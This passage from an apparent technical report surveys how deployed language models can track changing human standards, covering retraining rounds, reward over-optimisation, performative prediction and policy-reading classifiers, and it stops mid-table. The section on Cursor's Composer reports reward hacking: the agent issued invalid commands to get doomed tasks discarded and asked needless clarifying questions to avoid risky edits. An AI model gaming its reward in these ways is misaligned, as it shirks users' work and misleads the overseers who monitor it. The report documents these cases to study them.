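In the experiments, the supervisor was a planning algorithm called PETS, which improves as it learns how a robot moves. The learner imitated PETS with a much faster policy. In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, the learner performed almost as well as PETS and better than three other reinforcement learning methods, and it ran up to 80 times faster than PETS. It also followed PETS closely on a real surgical robot. There, it chose actions in about a twentieth of the time, but the robot's hardware limited the speedup for whole runs to about 1.5 times. The results show that a learner can keep up with an improving supervisor, but a human reviewer may not improve in the same way as a planning algorithm.

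### Applying the methods to language models

The learners in these studies were virtual characters and robots, not language models. Most had only a handful of possible actions, and one person usually watched each learner closely. A support assistant can give countless different replies, and its ratings come from many people who have seen different parts of its behaviour.

The shop can use the central idea without adopting COACH. It should record which version of the assistant each rating refers to, along with the date and the rater, and avoid treating a +5 for one version as equal to a +5 for another. If the anchor test for reactions to recent behaviour shows no effect, the ratings are closer to judgements of each reply on its own, and comparing them only within short windows would discard useful information.

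## Retraining in rounds instead of continuously

If the shop updated the assistant after every rating, almost every rating would be for a different version. Retraining in rounds avoids this because the shop keeps one version in service while it collects a batch of feedback, then trains the next version on the whole batch.

### How a round works

Each round has six steps:

1. The shop freezes the current assistant, so all replies in the round come from one policy.
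2. Reviewers label pairs of its replies, which gives on-policy data.
3. The shop refits the reward model to the new labels, usually together with older ones.
4. It freezes the reward model and trains the learner against it.
5. It checks the new version.
6. It deploys the new version, and the next round begins.

Freezing makes training more stable because the learner's target doesn't shift in response to its last few outputs. It also gives the shop time to inspect what changed. If the new version gives worse replies, the shop can keep the old version in service while it checks whether the reward model scored those replies too highly.

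Retraining in rounds delays the system's response to change. Suppose collecting labels takes seven days, training and checking take two more, and each version learns only from the latest round. After a change point, the shop takes ten days on average, and about two weeks at worst, to deploy a version that has learned mostly from new labels. On a busy topic, plain online learning could halve its error within an afternoon.

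On-policy data, meaning replies from the model being trained, is not always the most useful kind. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either the model's own replies or replies from an existing dataset. The same reward model labelled both kinds. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's replies to reference replies, after correcting for length. In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own replies and 3.1 from the dataset, while Zephyr gained 5.6 from its own replies and 12.7 from the dataset. Phi-2 became slightly worse with its own replies. In the second round, after a first round on the dataset, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own replies and only 3.0 from more of the dataset.

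Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn from varied replies first and good ones later. Variety also matters after a change in standards. If the assistant gives thorough replies 1% of the time, only about 20 of 1,000 on-policy pairs will contain one thorough and one brief reply, so the reviewers will have few chances to show that they now prefer thorough ones. The shop should add some thorough replies from another source.

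### Rescoring stored experience

Developers can also update the reward model several times while the learner is training. Each update changes the rewards the learner is trained to seek, and any experience it has stored still carries rewards from earlier reward models. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) explain in *PEBBLE* that Christiano and colleagues (2017) used on-policy reinforcement learning for this reason when they trained deep neural networks from human preferences. On-policy methods learn only from recent behaviour, so they cope better with changing rewards, but they need a lot of new experience.

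PEBBLE reuses old experience instead. It stores each situation s, the action a taken there, what happened next and the reward. At intervals, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of the learner's behaviour, and the reward model trains on these comparisons. PEBBLE then recomputes every stored reward with the new model:

$$r_i \leftarrow \hat r_{\text{new}}(s_i,a_i)\quad\text{for every stored } i.$$

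This takes computing time but no human time. Deep COACH could not do the same because it stored the human ratings, and nobody can recompute what a person would say today about an old action.

Lee and colleagues tested how much rescoring helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk from 1,400 comparisons. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward. Over ten runs, the robot walked much better with rescoring than without it. It did better still when it first explored on its own, which gave the teacher more varied clips to compare. On three walking and running tasks, the full method with 1,400 comparisons matched the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

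The test of rescoring covers one task, in which the teacher's standard stayed the same and only the reward model's estimate of it changed. Rescoring replaces the old reward model's scores, but if the new model was trained on outdated labels, its scores will reflect them. The shop should therefore decide how much weight to give its old labels, refit the reward model, and then rescore the stored replies.

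### Over-optimisation from round to round

Within a round, the learner trains against a fixed reward model that contains errors. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, the learner's score from such a model almost always keeps rising, while its score by true human preferences rises at first and then often falls, a problem called over-optimisation. A new round can correct this because reviewers label the replies that exploited the errors.

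Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Bai and colleagues with introducing training in rounds in 2022 to make up for a lack of labels on high-scoring replies. To test how well rounds work, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the teacher and a language model with 410 million parameters as the learner. The learner trained against much smaller reward models, most with 70 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the teacher compared replies to 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues averaged the results over eight runs for most settings.

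Retraining in rounds helped in every setting. In the first round, the teacher's scores turned negative once the learner moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive at similar distances for every method of combining labels or reward models. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

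Reward models trained on all labels from all rounds were clearly the best. Training on a sample of constant size from all rounds worked slightly better than using only the latest labels. Training on all labels takes more computation each round, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models themselves, by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With the smallest reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score had both come close to matching training on all labels by the fourth round.

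The starting point mattered too. The most reliable choice was to restart every round from the original model, as Bai and colleagues had done. When each round continued from the last policy, the learner over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average score from the teacher was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A compromise sets the new starting weights to

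$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

where θ_{k−1} are the weights at the end of the previous round and η is between 0 and 1. This improved steadily on average, but could not rescue runs that had over-optimised badly.

The simulated teacher never changed, so pooling was not tested under drift. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 pairs a round, and just before the fourth round the reviewers switch from preferring brief replies 80% of the time to preferring thorough ones 80% of the time. After that round, only 35% of the pooled labels favour thorough replies. A discount factor of 0.5 per round raises the weighted share to 52%, and using the latest round alone raises it to 80%. Wolf and colleagues attribute pooling's success to the larger amount of data, so after a change the shop may get some of the same benefit by collecting more new labels.

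Restarting from the original model also limits how far training can follow drift if that model is the reference policy. In the earlier example, users preferred thorough replies by 80 to 20, but the penalty let the share of thorough replies rise only from 1% to about 4%. If every round uses the same reference, the share stays at about 4% however many rounds the shop runs. If each round's final policy becomes the next reference, the odds of a thorough reply quadruple every round, and the share rises to 14% in the second round, 39% in the third and 72% in the fourth. But moving the reference also lets the reward model's errors add up from round to round. The shop could keep the original reference while the reviewers are stable and move it once anchor tests have confirmed a real change.

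### When to refresh the reward model

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried refreshing the reward model at fixed intervals and refreshing it only when they detected over-optimisation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. In each task, a stronger Claude model acted as the expert, writing detailed feedback and scoring each output. A copy of the model being trained served as a cheaper grader, so it could supply most of the rewards during training.

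They first trained each learner directly on the expert's scores to find how much it could improve. Using up to about 100,000 expert samples, this raised scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training against a grader that they never updated recovered 8% of the gain for the stories and 39% for the plans, even though they kept the version of each learner from before the expert's scores began to fall.

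In the runs with detection, the expert scored 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. If its scores had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last checkpoint, Ye and Benton revised the grader's instructions. In the other runs, they fine-tuned the grader on the expert's full written assessments at fixed intervals.

| Learner | How the grader changed | When | Share of the gain recovered | Reduction in expert samples |
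|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | New instructions | When the expert's scores fell | Up to 35% | About 50 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | Every 500 steps | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | Every 800 steps, with more data | 100% | 3 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | New instructions | When the expert's scores fell | About 35% | About 30 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | Every 250 steps | 100% | 10 times |

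The fixed intervals did better, but the comparison doesn't show that they are the better trigger, because the grader also learned differently. New instructions helped little after the first revision, and for Haiku 4.5 they did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Written feedback also mattered, since a grader trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round.

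Detecting over-optimisation also took many expert samples. The checks alone used 1,000 every 500 steps, while the lightest fixed schedule used 1,500 to fine-tune the grader in the same interval. Ye and Benton still recommend tracking over-optimisation when the grader relies on instructions, because they found it difficult to reverse.

They ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model whose standard stayed the same. With human reviewers, scores could also fall because the reviewers had changed, and the detector would raise the same alarm as it does for a stale reward model. The shop could refresh the reward model on a fixed schedule. After an alarm, it could relabel some anchors to find the cause and then bring the next refresh forward.

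### When deployment changes the next round's data

So far, deploying a new version has changed the replies that people judge, but not the standard they use. If customers come to expect long replies, each round also changes the standard used for the next round's labels. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyse problems of this kind in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

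Let θ be the parameters of the deployed model and 𝒟(θ) the distribution of data that people produce in response to it. Retraining on the latest data then means

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where ℓ is the loss. The data comes from people who responded to the old model, while the new model will face people who respond to it. Retraining has settled when the new model equals the old one. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

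Their condition for settling uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε is the largest distance that the data can move per unit of change in the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the model or the data. They prove that each retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous one did. So if

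$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

the changes shrink towards zero, and retraining settles at a single point from any starting point. If the sensitivity is higher, or if the loss lacks either property, there are cases in which it never settles.

For example, suppose θ is the level of detail in the assistant's replies and customers want a level of 1 + eθ, where e measures how strongly the current replies raise their expectations. The shop collects a round of feedback, sets the level to what customers want and repeats. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the process settles if e is between 0 and 1.

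| Round | Level with e = 0.5 | Level with e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

With e = 0.5, the level approaches 1/(1 − e) = 2, and the remaining distance halves each round. With e = 1.2, each increase raises expectations by a larger amount, so replies get longer without limit, and updating more often would only make them grow faster.

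People may also react in the opposite direction. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is 0 whenever the model's output is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. With each retraining, the output switches between 0 and 1, and it never settles. Reviewers who ask for brevity whenever replies are long, and for detail whenever they are short, could put the shop in the same cycle. An output of one half would have a lower loss, but retraining would move the model away from it.

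The shop can estimate e by comparing the small group of customers it keeps on an old version with the rest. Suppose that group gets replies at level 1 and wants 1.5, while the others get 1.5 and want 1.75. The level customers want rises by 0.25 when the level they get rises by 0.5, so e is about 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The proof does not apply to a language model, because its loss is not convex, but an estimate near or above 1 would be a clear warning against further retraining on the same ratings.

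Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, which excludes drift from outside causes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to change over time as well as with the model. Its regret bound for a learner that trains for many steps between deployments includes the total movement of the stable point. If that point moves by a fixed amount at every step, the bound grows in proportion to time, as it did for dynamic regret.

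### Why a settled point can be a bad one

Retraining settles when the model suits the people it has influenced, even if it is not good for them. With e = 0.5, the shop's customers would have wanted a detail level of 1 if the replies had not raised their expectations. They end up with 2, and the measured error is zero because they now want 2. If the extra detail only makes the replies take longer to read, the customers are worse off, but their ratings will not show it.

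A settled point can also fail to minimise the loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. The coin comes up heads with a probability above one half when a visible feature x is +1, and below one half when x is −1. Without any influence from the model, the gap from one half is μ. A model that predicts a gap of θ changes the actual gap to μ + εθ. Retraining settles at

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad\text{while the loss is lowest at}\qquad \theta_{\text{best}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

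If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, but a model at 0.33 has a slightly lower loss. It exaggerates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more biased and its outcomes easier to predict. In this example, the model with the lowest loss gets it partly by changing the outcomes it predicts, so a developer who minimises the loss over all deployments could be rewarding that influence.

If the loss does represent what matters, weak reactions to the model keep stable points close to the best point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of the best point, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Halving the sensitivity ε therefore halves this bound.

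### Deploying after every update or after many

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules under the same assumptions. Greedy deployment updates the model on one data point and releases it immediately. Lazy deployment makes many updates on data from people responding to the same version, then releases the result. Both reach the stable point if ε is below γ/β.

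Greedy deployment learns more slowly when people react strongly, because the standard moves away as the learner moves towards it. In the proof, the curvature that pulls the model towards its target falls from γ to γ − εβ. In the shop's example, with a step size of 0.1, the expected distance from the settled level takes 7 labels to halve if e = 0 and 69 if e = 0.9. Lazy deployment avoids this problem within a round because the standard doesn't move until the next release.

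The main advantage of lazy deployment is that it needs fewer releases. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to δ, greedy deployment needs a number of data points and releases of order 1/δ. If its rounds grow long enough, lazy deployment needs only about 1/√δ releases, but about 1/δ^{1.5} data points. For δ = 0.0001, ignoring constants, this means 100 releases and a million data points, compared with 10,000 of each for greedy deployment. If the rounds grow even faster, the bounds on releases and data both fall, and the amount of data approaches what greedy deployment needs.

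Suppose e = 0.9 and the shop sets the level to the average of 50 new labels each round. The distance from the settled level halves in about seven rounds, or 330 labels. Greedy deployment, with a step size that leaves the settled level equally noisy, also takes about 330 labels, but it releases a new version after each label. The shop loses no accuracy by waiting for a full round, and it has about seven versions to check instead of 330.

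Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found a similar division in simulations. When the task was to estimate an average, greedy deployment did better if reactions were weak and lazy deployment did better if they were strong. They also simulated a bank whose loan applicants changed their financial details to get better scores. When applicants could change a great deal, lazy deployment reached the stable point much faster, though neither method was guaranteed to reach it. Short rounds made faster progress early and longer ones did better later, which suggests a developer could lengthen the rounds as the system settles.

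### Cursor's live systems

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models far more often than once a week. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

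$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The company uses a policy-gradient method, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Its estimates are correct only for actions by the current policy, so each update needs fresh data. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement comes almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

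Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each round, they collect billions of tokens (units of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turn the users' responses into rewards, update the weights and run a set of tests. If nothing has become significantly worse, they deploy the result. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so they need large batches.

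In A/B tests, where different users get different versions at the same time, the company found the following changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, which it published without sample sizes or margins of error. They also do not isolate the effect of retraining every five hours. That would require a comparison with a model that learned from the same kind of feedback and the same rewards but in daily or weekly rounds.

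Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. At first, the company discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those tasks never counted against it. The company fixed this by treating invalid commands as negative examples.

The other problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the company noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

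In both cases, Composer had gained a way to opt out of the task and receive a reward of zero or close to it. The completion model can also opt out by showing nothing, but the company wants it to do so when a suggestion is likely to fail. Whether opting out is a fault depends on the task, and a developer should check the reward for every possible way of avoiding a task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to find with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when it isn't done. This is plausible for broken commands, but less so for code with hidden faults, which users may keep because they haven't noticed anything wrong.

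### Should deployed systems learn continually?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning, namely those that keep receiving a reward signal and work in an environment too complex for them to find the best policy. New situations arise, conditions and goals change, and the system's own actions alter what happens next. Any fixed policy will therefore eventually fall short, and ignoring the signal wastes a chance to improve.

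Behdin and colleagues' main examples are Cursor's completion model and Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers. Lyft has used live results to update its matching policy since 2021 and credits the system with over $30 million a year in additional revenue. The researchers also simulate a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning still works.

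The evidence supports updating deployed systems but gives little indication of how often to do so. As Behdin and colleagues present them, neither commercial case compares the same learner at different update speeds, and Cursor's model learns in rounds of up to two hours. In the pendulum simulation, only the physics changes and the reward stays correct, but a deployed system's reward stops being correct when reviewers become careless or the learner influences its customers.

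They accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, particularly if the system decides when to retrain. They object to leaving this decision to people, whose knowledge then limits when and how the system improves. They also point out that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes, in reply to the concern that fixed policies are safer because developers can test them thoroughly. Their reply is a good argument against never updating, but a developer who retrains in rounds does update the system, and can test each version before release.

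The case for faster updates is strongest when the signal is reliable. Christiano's bound on losses in low-stakes settings is proportional to the delay before new data takes effect, so updating every five hours instead of weekly would lower it by a factor of about 34. But the bound assumes that the training objective is right. If the reward has a loophole, faster updates let the learner exploit it more fully before anyone checks, and Composer could go through as many as 34 new versions between weekly reviews. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to signals that developers can trust, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy.

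They also treat the effect of a system's actions on its environment as a reason to keep learning. The results on performative prediction support this only when reactions are weak enough for retraining to converge. With e = 1.2, a learner that keeps adapting makes its replies longer and longer, while a frozen one would give customers stable but imperfect service.

The volume of feedback also limits how often a developer can update with proper checks. The shop needs about 1,100 ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 80% to 75%. Collecting ratings for both versions takes more than four days at 500 ratings a day, while a service of Cursor's size can collect as many almost immediately. The shop can still monitor its ratings continuously and withdraw a bad version at any time, but if it releases a new version every day, most of its decisions to keep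 one will be based on too little evidence.

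## Giving the model the current standard as input

All the methods so far store the teacher's standard in the learner's weights, so a change in the standard requires more training. A developer can instead leave the weights alone, supply the standard as text with each prompt, and edit that text when the standard changes. The assistant then draws its reply from π(y|x, c), where c is the text describing what currently counts as a good reply. This text can be a written policy, a store of past corrections or a record of what the user currently wants.

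### Editing one document

Suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 May. The assistant receives the returns policy with every question about returns, so once an employee changes one number in the policy file, the next reply can follow the new rule.

If the shop had trained the rule into the weights, it would need new labels. Suppose 600 of its stored preference pairs concern returns, and the preferred reply usually offers 30 days. From 1 May, these labels reward a wrong answer. The shop would have to remove them, collect pairs in which the 14-day reply wins, and retrain. With weekly rounds, this would take about ten days on average. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), which covers video and post moderation, states that collecting data, labelling it and retraining typically takes weeks.

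Editing a document works only if someone knows about the change and can describe it. Nobody announces a gradual shift in customers' taste, so the shop still needs anchor sets and change detectors. The document must also describe the standard itself, because adding only the time step to prompts barely helped in Son and colleagues' experiments.

A model trained on thousands of replies offering 30-day returns may keep offering them even when the new policy is in its input. *LPG* (2026) describes a test for a similar problem in guardrails, which are models that check whether a text breaks a policy. The test deletes only the rule that a text broke, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail, did so in only 36%. The shop can run a similar check by asking the same 200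 returns questions under the old and new policies and counting how many answers change as they should.

### Classifiers that read the policy

The model that judges replies can also take the standard as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional safety classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a policy and a text together, reason about them and give a verdict, so the policy can be changed without retraining. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained to apply policies by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

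The accuracy figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, an answer counts as correct only if it is right under every policy supplied. The other two tests use F1, which is high only when a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Right under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
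|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The table doesn't include a conventional classifier, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer gives up for a policy that is easy to edit. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, but gives no figures. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. The company often runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner.

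Later tests show that models apply some kinds of policy much less reliably than others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The first policy contains independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third states similar rules using invented concepts that it defines. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

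| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy at once | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact match requires judging every rule correctly, which gets harder as the policies grow from 16 rules on average to 29 and then 33. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 in 31%. The greater length could therefore explain most of GPT-5.5's first drop, but not its second, since the same accuracy would still give 26% with 33 rules.

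For gpt-oss-safeguard, the main problem was combining the rules. Its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the related rules already picked out for it. This takes more computing because the model runs once per rule. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because of a single phrase and missed context that ruled it out. If the shop's new policy reads "14 days, or 30 for faulty goods", a model could wrongly allow 30 days because a customer mentions that the previous parcel was faulty.

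Performance under one policy may not carry over to another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guardrails on pictures whose correct verdict depends on the policy. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B scored 62.5 on policy families from the benchmark's training data and 39.5 on definitions held out from it, though the second set may be harder.

The shop could also use a model that reads the policy as a reward model. After 1 May, it would edit the policy, have the reward model score stored replies again and train the assistant on the new scores. The shop wouldn't have to relabel the replies, but it would still have to retrain the assistant, which could still learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

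### Using feedback as an instruction

A developer can also train a model so that its users can choose the standard later. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on replies paired with written comments, and place each comment in the input. The model learns to produce the kind of reply that would earn the comment. In the ideal case,

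$$\pi(y|x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,p(c|x,y),$$

where p(c|x,y) is the probability that reply y receives comment c. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's replies are thorough, and reviewers write "explains every step" about 90% of thorough replies and 5% of brief ones. Asking for that comment raises the share of thorough replies to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. If customers later want brief replies, the shop asks for a different comment.

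Luo and colleagues report results that match or beat standard methods based on numerical rewards, but they did not study drift. The approach should handle drift better if the comments describe replies than if they praise them. "Explains every step" means much the same after customers' tastes change, but a model asked for an "excellent" reply would produce whatever reviewers called excellent during training.

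### Lessons from finished tasks

A policy document may leave out much of what an assistant needs to know. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether agents with frozen weights could fill such gaps by keeping notes. It used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer by searching about 700 policy documents and changing records in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

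The experiment had three conditions. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between conversations. In the "experience" condition, the agent also had a memory and learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". If it had failed without receiving a correction, it could only record what to avoid. In later conversations, it decided when to search these notes. The researchers ran the full set of 97 tasks four times in a row, for 388 conversations per condition.

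| Model | Condition | Success rate over all four trials | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections after failures | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections after failures | 39.7% | 62 |

The gains appeared only after repeated trials. In the first trial, Mistral Large solved between 5 and 9 tasks in every condition. By the fourth, it solved 14 with success-or-failure feedback and 23 with corrections. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with success-or-failure feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 tasks in the first trial to 48 in the fourth.

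The learning was not always stable. After Mistral Large solved a task, it solved the same task again in the next trial 88% of the time with success-or-failure feedback, but only 65% with corrections. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 83% of the time.

The notes also helped other models. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5's finished notes, compared with 17.0% while building its own. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes. A company that replaces its model may therefore be able to keep what the old one learned, whereas lessons stored in the weights stay with the old model.

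Each task in this study had the same correct outcome in all four trials, so the results show that the agents learned without weight updates, but not that they could track a changing standard. The results also don't show that the agents improved at new tasks. The agent reached the last tasks in the first trial after writing notes on most of the others, yet first-trial success was no better than the baseline's. For the shop, the results are most relevant to recurring questions.

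The feedback was also free of errors, because a program produced it by comparing the database with the correct answer. Tablan and colleagues point out that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but they leave noise outside the paper's scope. They mention other functions of their memory system, such as ranking notes by estimated reliability, but do not test how well these handle wrong feedback. They work for the company that makes the system, and they ran each condition once.

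### Preferences the user has outgrown

A record of what one customer wants can go out of date without anyone noticing. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect that a user's life has changed. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. For each question, a model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

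To make the simulation realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Each participant rated six preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the test includes only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had answered incorrectly without the history. Much of the difficulty was unrelated to changes in preferences. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly.

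A smaller test better isolates the effect of change. The researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to 200 changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. This suggests that the models often failed to infer the change even when the conversations contained enough evidence for it.

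Searching the history didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it received ten messages selected by a standard keyword search (BM25) instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, less often than a random selection would have. A message about a new job may not share any words with a question about conversational style. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a system that builds memories from conversations, and 19.3% with the full history. Notes written by the two newer models lowered their scores to 21.5% and 42.0%, even though the models had been told to record changes.

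Models had less difficulty in an earlier benchmark, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), when users stated both preferences openly. They followed the later of two conflicting preferences better than they followed a preference stated alone. So if a customer's circumstances seem to have changed, the shop should ask what she wants now and write the answer in her record, rather than rely on keeping more of her old conversations.

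### Training a model to favour recent turns

In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) trained models to give less weight to old parts of a conversation. State inertia is a model's tendency to keep acting on information that the user has since updated, such as by recommending spicy food to someone who now has a stomach ache. The method, DZ-TiDPO, changes both the training loss and the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one.

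In the loss, recent turns count for more, and the weight of older ones falls faster when the latest message closely resembles an earlier one, which Liao treats as a sign of a correction. The change to attention adds

$$B = \begin{cases}0 & \text{for the system prompt,}\\[2pt] -\lambda\,\Delta/\tau & \text{for a message } \Delta \text{ turns ago}\end{cases}$$

to the attention scores. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which therefore lose no weight with age. With Liao's values of λ = 0.5 and τ = 8, a message from 8 turns ago has its weight multiplied by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. After 40 turns, the factor is 0.08. In the dynamic version, τ also shrinks when the latest message resembles an earlier one.

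Liao tested the method on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from 2024, using conversations that spanned several sessions. A language model judged whether each method's replies were better than the original model's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Share of comparisons won | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
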